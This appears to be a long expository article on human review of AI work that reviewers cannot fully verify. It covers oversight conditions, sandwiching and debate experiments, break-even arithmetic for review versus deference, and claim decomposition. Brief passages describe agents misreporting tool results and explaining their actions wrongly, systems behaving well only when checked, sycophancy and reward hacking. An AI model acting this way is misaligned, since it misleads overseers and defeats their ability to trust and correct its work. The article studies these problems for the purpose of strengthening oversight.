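# Human checks on AI work that people cannot fully verify

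## What the epistemic gap is and what human checks are meant to do

In human review of AI output, a person checks an AI system's work before anyone relies on it, or later in an audit. Radiologists review software's readings of scans, judges review computer estimates of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and programmers review AI-written code. Review assumes that the person can tell good work from bad. AI systems now produce code, proofs, diagnoses and research that the people responsible for them cannot fully check, and that assumption is doubtful for much of this work.

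For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, about how they supervise software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks largely on their own. One participant, P15, had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language P15 had not known a month earlier. P15 admitted to being no judge of Go, but said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

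P15 could establish that the feature ran and that each line looked like reasonable code, but not whether a fluent Go programmer would have accepted it. For instance, Go functions return errors as ordinary values, and a program that discards one will compile and run normally until the error matters. A newcomer can read the line that discards the error repeatedly and see nothing wrong with it.

The epistemic gap is the difference between the claims in an AI system's output or reasoning and what its human overseers can verify themselves. It exists even when the output is correct. P15 reported no fault in the feature, and the code may have been excellent, but P15 could not have verified that by reading it.

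Several related terms describe parts of the same problem. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), on AI agents that carry out financial transactions, defines a "verifiability gap" as G = max(0, R − V), where R is the amount of verification that the agent's delegated authority requires and V is the amount the institution can still perform. The gap is zero while V keeps up with R, and it opens when an institution hands over authority faster than it builds the means to check how the agent uses it. Unlike the plain notion of an epistemic gap, this definition accounts for how much the ignorance matters. R varied widely among the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study. P01 let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration, while P17, working on a larger system, approved every line because colleagues would make decisions relying on P17 to know what each line did. P15's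 ignorance of Go would hardly have mattered in a demo. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a change over time in which a person's results improve with AI assistance while their own understanding decays, until it falls below the minimum that oversight needs.

### Why reviewers cannot check the work

The gap has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some work is too hard for the person checking it, though many things that are hard to find are easy to confirm. For example, anyone who can multiply can verify that two large numbers are the factors of a third. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a study of university mathematics, calls this kind of check bounded. Supervising takes less effort than doing the work when a bounded check exists, but otherwise the reviewer needs the full competence that the work itself demands. A student who can recite the formal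 definition of a limit but cannot use it will struggle to validate an AI-generated argument that does use it. The student may also sincerely say that they follow the argument, and so never realise that they should doubt it. P15's "looked legit" may be the same kind of judgment.

The study counts research-level argument among the tasks without a bounded check. That is now too broad for mathematics, because a program called a proof checker can test every step of a proof written in a formal language, leaving people to judge only whether the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. Most professional work has no formal version. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Their example is research on keeping advanced AI systems safe. They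 argue that such research, once automated, would contain errors nobody notices, even if the AI systems doing it had no wish to sabotage it. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it identifies a real weakness of review by committee, because a second reviewer will tend to repeat the first one's mistake if people misjudge a question in the same direction.

Reviewers are well able to check other work, but there is too much of it. P13 complained about how much code agents write. P11 had to reread everything after each correction, since an agent that fixes one thing may alter several others. At that rate, the reviewer of a 500-line change that needs three rounds of fixes reads 2,000 lines. The reading is also slow. P01 once wanted to make a change about as minor as a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the agent's program was put together. Long reports also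 take work to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that open-ended text and code often have no single correct answer to compare them with, so the reader has to judge each part on its merits.

In other cases the reviewer sees the answer but cannot follow how the system got there. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes opacity that disclosure would fix from opacity that it would not. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, was opaque because its maker kept the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but still let judges consult the program, though it required written warnings and forbade judges to let the program determine a sentence. Disclosing the method would have solved this problem, since anyone with statistical training could then have assessed it. Rost argues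 that disclosure is no longer enough for the most capable current models, because an overseer with full access to a model's internal parameters and training records may still be unable to evaluate it. This distinction is useful even without Rost's larger thesis that opacity changes in kind as AI systems surpass their overseers, which Rost offers as a hypothesis based on six cases rated by one person.

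An agent's reasoning can be as hard to follow when the record is very long as when it is hidden. An agent may take hundreds of recorded steps, and P05 found that watching and criticising each one was not feasible at working speed. P16 had stopped trying to check every step and looked only at the plan and the result.

Finally, a system may misdescribe its own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives the example of tool hallucination, in which an agent makes up a tool, calls a real one with the wrong settings, or misreports what a tool returned. P10 estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about a tenth of the time, and no less confident when they were wrong. Fluent prose can mislead readers without any intent to deceive. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) coins the word "epistemia"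 for the reader's resulting "feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment." The paper's wider claim, that language models only continue text and form no picture of the world, is contested, but its observation about readers holds whether or not that claim is true.

More time would help P11 and P13. It would have done little for P15, who would have needed months to learn a language properly, and nothing for the Wisconsin court. A clearer explanation from the agent might help someone who is lost in a long record, but not if the explanation itself is false.

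### Verifying the output and verifying the process

A reviewer who cannot judge work directly may still have reasons to trust or distrust it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a physicist can read a string theory textbook and test its claims, while someone who doesn't know physics can ask who wrote it, how they are regarded, and whether other physicists reviewed it.

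Most real judgments combine the two, and Carlsmith's example of an alibi shows how closely they depend on each other. Bob tells a detective a detailed and consistent story about the night of a murder. The detective believes it partly because of the detail and consistency, and partly because a man like Bob could hardly make up a false story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's procedure for checking code may be good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. The procedure is adequate as long as the manager has separate reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any.

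People usually have those separate reasons when they work with human colleagues. They have fewer with AI systems, so they have to rely more on examining the work directly, just as that is becoming harder. For P15, process evidence would have been a record of how this agent performed on Go tasks that experts had graded. P15 would have learned more from that record than from reading the code again.

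The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already rely on improvised forms of process evidence. Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. P07 gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Both habits are reasonable but weak, since an agent can depart from its plan, and two agents that learned from similar material can make the same mistake. Many participants accepted test results instead of reading the code. Test results are evidence about the output, and they are only as good as the tests. P08 thought developers could stop looking at the code altogether, but only if the tests captured everything the designer wanted.

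Carlsmith describes two more systematic sources of process evidence. One is to study how an AI system behaves where people can check it and ask whether the good behaviour carries over to where they can't. If researchers can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1, test it on level 2, and cautiously infer how it will do on level 3. The other is transparency research, in which researchers try to infer a system's aims or reasoning from its internal workings. A system that behaves well only where it expects a check would defeat the behavioural method, and a sufficiently capable one might defeat transparency methods too. Even without such scheming, a system can learn to flatter the evaluator's biases (sycophancy) or to satisfy the test without doing the task (reward hacking), so that its record overstates the quality of its work.

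### Keeping the reviewer reliable

Neither sort of evidence is worth much if the person weighing it is exhausted, unqualified or eager to approve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risk of using it. Because oversight is deliberate, some organisation has to assign the job, train people for it and give them time. The paper's example is software that highlights possible bleeding on a head scan and attaches a probability to it. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the image and decides what to do. The hospital can support that decision by having a senior radiologist audit diagnoses, having a safety officer watch for a decline in the software's accuracy, and setting aside an agreed amount of time for the work.

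An integrity check tests the output or its record. Examples are comparing the highlighted region with the scan, recomputing a figure, tracing a quotation to its source and running a proof checker. Auditing the radiologist's decisions and allowing time for them act instead on the person who does the judging. The literature has no settled name for such arrangements, and "human integrity mechanism" is not an established term. Its working definition here is an arrangement that keeps human review competent, attentive, independent and honest enough to serve as a check on AI output.

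The nearest precedent comes from political theory. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from evidence that human overseers are unreliable, either because they lack competence or because they have bad incentives. Democracies have long faced this problem with officials, and they build distrust into institutions by requiring officials to give reasons, limiting their time in office, and having some decisions made collectively. Laux proposes treating the overseers of AI in the same way, including both those who can affect a decision as it is made and those who review it afterwards. Laux wrote chiefly about public bodies, while the European Union was still drafting the AI Act. In Laux's reading, the Act's legal duty of oversight came with little guidance on how to make oversight effective. The principles are a design proposal and have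 not been tested in a trial.

An organisation needs both kinds of measure. A failing test suite gives no protection if a hurried reviewer overrides it. A conscientious reviewer with nothing to test the output against ends up in roughly the same position as P15.

### The four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives from that what an overseer needs. It counts an overseer as effective if and only if they have causal power (some action of theirs would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry out the action) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out). A person needs all four to avert a risk reliably. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on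 the setting.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. P15 would have lacked it if the Go code had gone live before the review, or if the release had been certain to go ahead regardless of the review's outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn in particular against pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. An objection form that nobody reads would also be a pseudo-option.

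Self-control is the reviewer's ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Lack of sleep and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. P15's attention could lapse in the same way at the fortieth file of the evening while their eyes kept moving down the page, and the record would still show a complete review.

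An overseer can lack the right intentions without being malicious. P15 both shipped the feature and judged whether it was fit to ship. Sterz and colleagues describe this kind of role conflict in a manager who has to fill posts with the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the hiring software. A developer with a deadline may be more willing to accept a doubtful line of code. In the extreme case, the overseer wants the harm, as when a racist uses the power to override a university's admissions software against applicants of colour.

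Suppose P15 had been alert, able to block the release and concerned only with getting it right. The review still would not have established that the code was sound, because P15 did not know enough Go. P15 lacked epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of one's decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.

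The epistemic gap is a shortage of this one condition, which honesty and diligence alone cannot supply. Diligence can still provide access where the problem is volume, and over a long enough time it can build expertise. Honesty helped too, since P15's most valuable statement was the admission of being no judge of Go, and an employer could have responded by finding someone who was. But within the review itself, more care meant rereading the same lines with the same limited knowledge of Go. It may even have done some harm, because "every line reviewed" sounds to an outsider like a much stronger assurance than it was. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the power to take it, and that a badly designed role creates an illusion of human control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

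The four conditions come from conceptual analysis and are supported only by the argument for them. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law restated them as what effective oversight depends on. That is a sign of acceptance but not independent confirmation, because Langer and Sterz, who helped write the original analysis, presented it there. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence off the list because they regard it as something that makes the conditions, above all epistemic access, easier to meet.

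Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, reduces what access a reviewer has. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition that describes it as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." The bias grows as machines improve, since people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a system seldom fails. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of it in developers such as P14, who usually trusts the model's use of an unfamiliar software library. They also call this trust by necessity, which needs a different remedy. A reminder or a better-designed job may help a reviewer who could look for evidence but doesn't, but a reminder to be vigilant would not have taught P14 the library.

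Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, and an AI system's answer can supply that belief. Sterz and colleagues describe a judge who sees a high risk score and then selectively notices facts that fit it. P13 compared an agent's changes with the agent's own explanation of them and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said." That comparison can expose an inconsistency, but the explanation and the code will match if both rest on the same misunderstanding.

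Training and good job design can weaken both habits. A separate field, scalable oversight, aims to give reviewers the access they lack. It studies how weaker judges can supervise more capable AI systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes its approach as using AI to amplify people's ability to oversee AI. One method splits a large evaluation into parts small enough for a person to judge, and another has AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can close every epistemic gap. A crowd of untrained online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many debates they heard, and physicists might be in the same position with superhuman physics.

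Researchers test these methods with sandwiching, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as the usual frame for experiments in the field. It involves three parties: a person without the relevant expertise, an AI system that can do the task but may not be trying to do what people want, and an expert whose answers serve as the reference for the other two. In the Go case, P15 would be the non-expert and the coding agent the capable system. The case lacks a fluent Go programmer, who could grade the code and then grade P15's verdict on it.

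## Measuring whether reviewers can tell right from wrong

An employer with no fluent Go programmer to grade P15's verdicts has only poor evidence of how reliable those reviews are. P15's confidence is weak evidence, and so is a lack of complaints, because an error that a reviewer cannot see may take months to cause trouble. It makes sense to measure the reviewers' accuracy before trying to improve it. Longer reviews, clearer explanations and second reviewers all cost money, and nobody can tell whether they help without knowing how often the reviewers were right before.

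The test needs questions whose answers experts know and the reviewers don't. Reviewers who already know the answers would show only that they know the subject, and nobody could mark the test if the answers were unknown. The test also needs a score for the AI system working alone. This score is the deference baseline, the accuracy an organisation would get by accepting every AI answer. Review adds accuracy only if reviewers working with the AI score above this baseline. Suppose radiologists improve from 80% to 88% with the help of software that scores 92% alone. The hospital would be more accurate if it accepted every answer from the software.

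### Sandwiching experiments

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, so called because the AI system's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a full version of the design and reports an early, simplified test of it. In the full version, non-experts adjust the AI system until they are satisfied with its work, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then grade the result. If it is bad, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory no expert will be available to grade the result.

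In the simplified test, participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story, so ordinary readers could serve as non-experts.

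| Task | Person alone | Model alone, best prompting | Person with model | Published expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

People using the model beat the deference baseline by about ten points on both tasks. This is encouraging, but each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each for scoring far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Dropping them was defensible, since someone who outperforms the model is no longer a non-expert, but it left four people per task. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real reviewers seldom do, so they could learn when to trust the model.

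Participants also became overconfident on MMLU when they used the model. Their average confidence rose from 54% without it to 80% with it, overtaking their accuracy. When the four participants' pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Later researchers have kept the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software specification documents and measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision. But the design needs experts who outperform the system, and they are becoming harder to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that leading AI systems have passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of bounded tasks. An organisation without such experts can still use questions that a later event or a mechanical check has settled, such as old scans from patients who later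 had a biopsy. It can also handicap the reviewers, as the five-minute limit did.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone without judging any of the model's answers, by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and suggest that this explains some of the gain on MMLU. If participants had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have gone with better answers. Instead, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none.

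The evidence is a correlation, and hard questions would produce long conversations anyway. But a rough calculation shows how much the strategy could raise scores. MMLU questions offer four choices, so someone who scores 57% unaided might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. The model, asked plainly, was also right 57% of the time. If the person copied the model instead of guessing, and the model did equally well on those questions, the pair would score about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on the questions people found hard.

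A strategy like this stops working as models improve, because it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't. Once the model knows them too, people can contribute only by spotting bad answers, and the experiment may never have measured how well they do that.

On QuALITY, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer, and participants who had not read the story could hardly have known the answers already. Several had asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. Anyone can do this integrity check, and it may explain why people added something despite starting with so little knowledge.

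For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted questions where prior knowledge would be of little use. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Experts wrote or adapted them so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the wording into a search engine.

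For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer with reasoning from a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." They revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave final estimates. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

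GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference well within chance. Accepting every answer unread would have been at least as accurate and taken about 16 fewer hours.

The participants also grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Their written explanations suggest that they treated finding no contradiction as strong evidence that an answer was right. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. That would be a reasonable inference for a surgeon, who would probably come across any contradiction, but it was weak evidence for a layperson, who might easily miss one in 20 minutes.

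The guidance was part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the twelve items GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Bonuses did not obviously help either. According to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a later wave of participants could earn a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer, and they scored 74% and 75%.

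The extended version also describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to tell much about whether seeing the AI's answer made anyone less accurate. The results do suggest that a web search and GPT-4 were each right about three quarters of the time, and that people who had both did no better than people who had one.

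Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-choice questions with lay judges, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Expert judges, or a task that is easier to check, might give a different result. The model is also more than three years old. A current one would set a higher baseline and make fewer blunders for a layperson to catch, but it might write better research questions, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

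An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggested a more promising method. They had 192 people chat with an older model that was right 75% of the time. Those who only chatted scored 69%, and those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%. The arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

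*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether debate helps people judge correctly, with 507 human participants across its experiments. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy was about 50% when judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which was assigned to argue one side whether or not it was true.

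Whether it would beat deference is a separate question. In the same study, GPT-5.2, one of the models used as a weaker judge, chose the right answer 85% of the time before reading any debate. The human figure is low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Even so, anyone who only wanted to get these questions right would have done far better to accept GPT-5.2's answers.

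### The break-even rule

A reviewer changes the accuracy of AI output in two ways, by correcting wrong answers and by overturning right ones. Let a be the AI system's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that reviewers correct, and o the share of its right answers that they overturn. Accuracy after review is then a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c. Subtracting a gives the condition for review to beat the deference baseline:

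(1 − a) × c > a × o

In words, the AI's error rate times the share of wrong answers corrected must exceed its accuracy times the share of right answers overturned.

Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and reviewers correct 20% of its errors but overturn 8% of its right answers. They gain 5 percentage points and lose 6, which leaves 74%. Recchia and colleagues' control group also scored 74%, but the rates here are invented, and other pairs of rates would give the same total. If the AI is right 95% of the time and reviewers overturn only 2% of its right answers, they lose 1.9 points. Since the AI's errors make up only 5 points, reviewers must correct 38% of them to break even. At 99% accuracy, reviewers who overturn 2% of right answers lower accuracy even if they correct every error.

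The detection rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that a reviewer stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that a reviewer wrongly stops or changes. On a two-choice question, the detection rate equals c, because rejecting one answer selects the other, and the false rejection rate equals o. In open-ended work, the share of errors corrected can be well below the detection rate. For example, a lawyer may rightly strike out a contract clause that an AI system drafted but replace it with another bad one.

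*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for a method that overrules the majority among several AI answers. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues (wrong answers made right) minus the number of regressions (right answers made wrong), divided by the number of cases. Applying this to human review reduces the amount of expert grading needed. If reviewers handled 1,000 outputs and changed 40, an expert would have to grade only those 40, before and after the change, to find out whether the review raised accuracy. To estimate how many errors the reviewers missed, the expert would also have to grade a sample of the outputs they accepted, or the organisation could plant known errors among the real work.

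*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people received AI advice and then made the final decision. The datasets contain more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, but people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. Compared with following the AI every time, people therefore gained about 10 percentage points of accuracy by keeping correct answers and lost about 14 by rejecting correct advice.

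These people corrected about 45% of the AI's errors but overturned 18% of its right answers, and at that rate they needed to correct 60% of the errors to break even. An employer who counted only the corrected errors would have thought 45% a very good result. The figures are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI alone.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns against that kind of count, because someone who rejects everything gets full marks on a test that scores only the errors people catch. The paper recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring how often people change each. It then uses signal detection theory to separate two things that produce those rates, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person tells errors from sound work. It is calculated as d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where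 H is the share of errors corrected, F is the share of true statements changed, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The criterion is how much doubt the person needs before acting. The illustrative reviewer who corrects 20% of errors and overturns 8% of right answers has a d′ of about 0.56, where zero would mean no ability to tell them apart.

The distinction matters because an employer can change a reviewer's criterion much more easily than their sensitivity. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer should start with odds of 19 to 1 that a given answer is right. On a two-choice question, overriding that answer makes sense only if the evidence the reviewer finds is more than 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. If the system is right 75% of the time, the threshold is 3 times. Reviewers who keep the habits they formed with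 a weaker system will therefore start to do net harm as the system improves, even if their judgment is as good as before.

### Evidence from other human-AI studies

Results below the deference baseline were common before current AI systems existed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

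The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One research team tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. If so, human review adds most where the epistemic gap is small.

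Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since used AI agents to update their analysis. The agents search for new studies, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* reports the October 2026 run, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

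The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. The rest came from experiments that never tested the AI alone, so they cannot show whether people added anything to it. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies differ in many other ways, so the researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments. The analysis is itself AI work that people have only partly checked. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and had a model from a different company audit another 30.

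Results in medicine are similar. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Physicians with access missed most of the possible improvement, although they were consulting the model as they worked, which is not quite the same as reviewing its output.

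### When review is worth having anyway

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and organisations usually have good reason not to. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that weighs the cost of an error against the cost of review. Suppose an output has probability q of being correct, an error costs L, review costs k, and the probability of an error after review is r. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − q)L and reviewing it has an expected cost of k + rL, so review is worth paying for if q < 1 − r − k/L.

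Suppose an output is 99% likely to be correct, and a £5 review would reduce the chance of error to 0.4%. If an error would cost £200, accepting the output without review costs £2 on average, while reviewing it costs £5.80. If an error would cost £10,000, the averages are £100 and £45, so the review is worth paying for. But if reviewed outputs are still wrong at least 1% of the time, the review isn't worth paying for, however much an error would cost.

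That rule treats every error on a given output as equally harmful. Review can also be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, provided reviewers are good at catching the most harmful errors. Suppose an AI system handles 950 of 1,000 payments correctly, and five of its 50 errors send large sums to fraudsters. Reviewers stop four of those five and fix five of the other 45, but they also block 19 legitimate payments. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. If a fraud costs £10,000 and any other mistake £100, total losses fall from £54,500 to £15,900, not counting the reviewers' wages. These numbers are invented, but it is common for missed frauds to do much more harm than wrongly blocked payments, which usually lead to a delay and an apology.

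Review can also protect against later drops in an AI system's performance. The deference baseline describes how the system performed when it was tested. An update or an unfamiliar type of case can lower that performance without warning, as physicians find when diagnostic software starts to fail. An organisation that has dropped review may be slow to notice.

Both arguments depend on reviewers catching rare events, which people do badly. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people sorting images of white blood cells, notes that when abnormal cells are rare, people answer "normal" more often and miss more of the abnormal ones. Asking several people may not solve this, because everyone who sees the same run of normal cells can drift toward answering "normal". *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that verifying an AI system's output can become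 more expensive as the system gets more accurate, because its errors become rarer. A higher volume of work can also outweigh the gain in accuracy. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

An organisation that justifies review by the severe errors it stops has to measure separately how often reviewers catch those errors. This takes a large test when the errors are rare. If five payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, a random sample of 200 will contain one fraud on average, and whether reviewers catch a single fraud shows very little about their detection rate. Adding frauds to the sample makes the estimate more precise, but reviewers may then catch a larger share of them than they would at work, where frauds are rarer.

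## Reducing what the reviewer has to take on trust

A technical report can contain a hundred or more claims, and a reviewer who cannot judge the whole report can often judge most of them. For example, someone who knows nothing about surgery can check the total of a column of operating times. If the reviewer first splits the report into separate claims, machines can check some of them and experts can focus on those that need their knowledge. This also gives the reviewer a list of the claims that nobody has checked.

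### Sorting the claims in a report

Suppose an AI system has written scheduling software for a hospital's operating theatres, along with a 30-page report recommending that the hospital adopt it. The reviewer first splits the report into claims that could each be true or false independently. "In a simulation of last year's operations, the scheduler cut overruns by 31% at no extra cost" contains three claims: that the simulation used last year's operations, that overruns fell by 31%, and that costs did not rise. The reviewer also lists unstated claims. For example, a report that cites six studies of scheduling software implies that its author did not leave out a seventh with worse results. Another claim is that the findings justify the recommendation, which can be false even if every finding is true.

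The reviewer then asks of each claim what would show it to be false, and who or what could find that out. Here are illustrative figures for a report with 120 claims:

| What can check the claim | Example | Claims at first | Claims once the AI supplies data and code | Review time for the later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | The scheduler never books two patients into one theatre at once | 46 | 58 | 3.5 hours in all |
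| A person with sources or a calculator | The hospital cancelled 412 operations last year | 48 | 44 | 4.4 hours (6 minutes each) |
| An expert's judgment | Staff can safely prepare a theatre for the next patient in 25 minutes | 18 | 12 | 5 hours (25 minutes each) |
| Nothing at present | The waiting list will fall by 18% within two years | 8 | 6 | 1.5 hours (15 minutes each, to record what depends on them) |

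The counts change because the reviewer can ask the AI for material that makes a claim easier to check. The 31% figure initially needs an expert, since nobody can tell from a paragraph of prose whether a simulation was sound. Once the AI provides the code and the hospital's records, a machine can rerun the simulation, and the expert has to judge only whether its settings were realistic. The whole review takes about 18 hours, including four to split the report and request the material, compared with 50 hours if an expert spent 25 minutes on every claim.

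However, the material has to show whether the claim is true. Advice on how to investigate the claim may not help, as Recchia and colleagues found when they gave people research questions written by GPT-4.

The reviewer should first mark the claims on which the recommendation depends, then check those before the others. There may be only 20 or so, and the review can end if one of them fails. If the main reason to buy the software is the predicted fall in the waiting list, checking the other 119 claims will not settle whether to buy it. A three-month trial in two theatres would at least provide some evidence.

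An AI system can draft the list of claims, but later checks will miss any claim left off the list. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing a few pages at random, listing their claims by hand and comparing the two lists.

### What a proof checker establishes

Machines can take over more of the checking in mathematics than in any other field. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which an author writes a theorem and its proof formally. Authors seldom write out every logical step, and instead use programs called tactics to search for the steps and fill them in. Lean then passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by the developer ammkrn, explains that nobody has to trust the tactics because the kernel checks whatever they produce. For the same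 reason, nobody has to trust the judgment of an AI system that wrote the proof.

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of picking an entry from every row so that no two share a column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products, and there is a fast way to compute it. But Valiant conjectured that for the permanent of an n × n table, the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of n.

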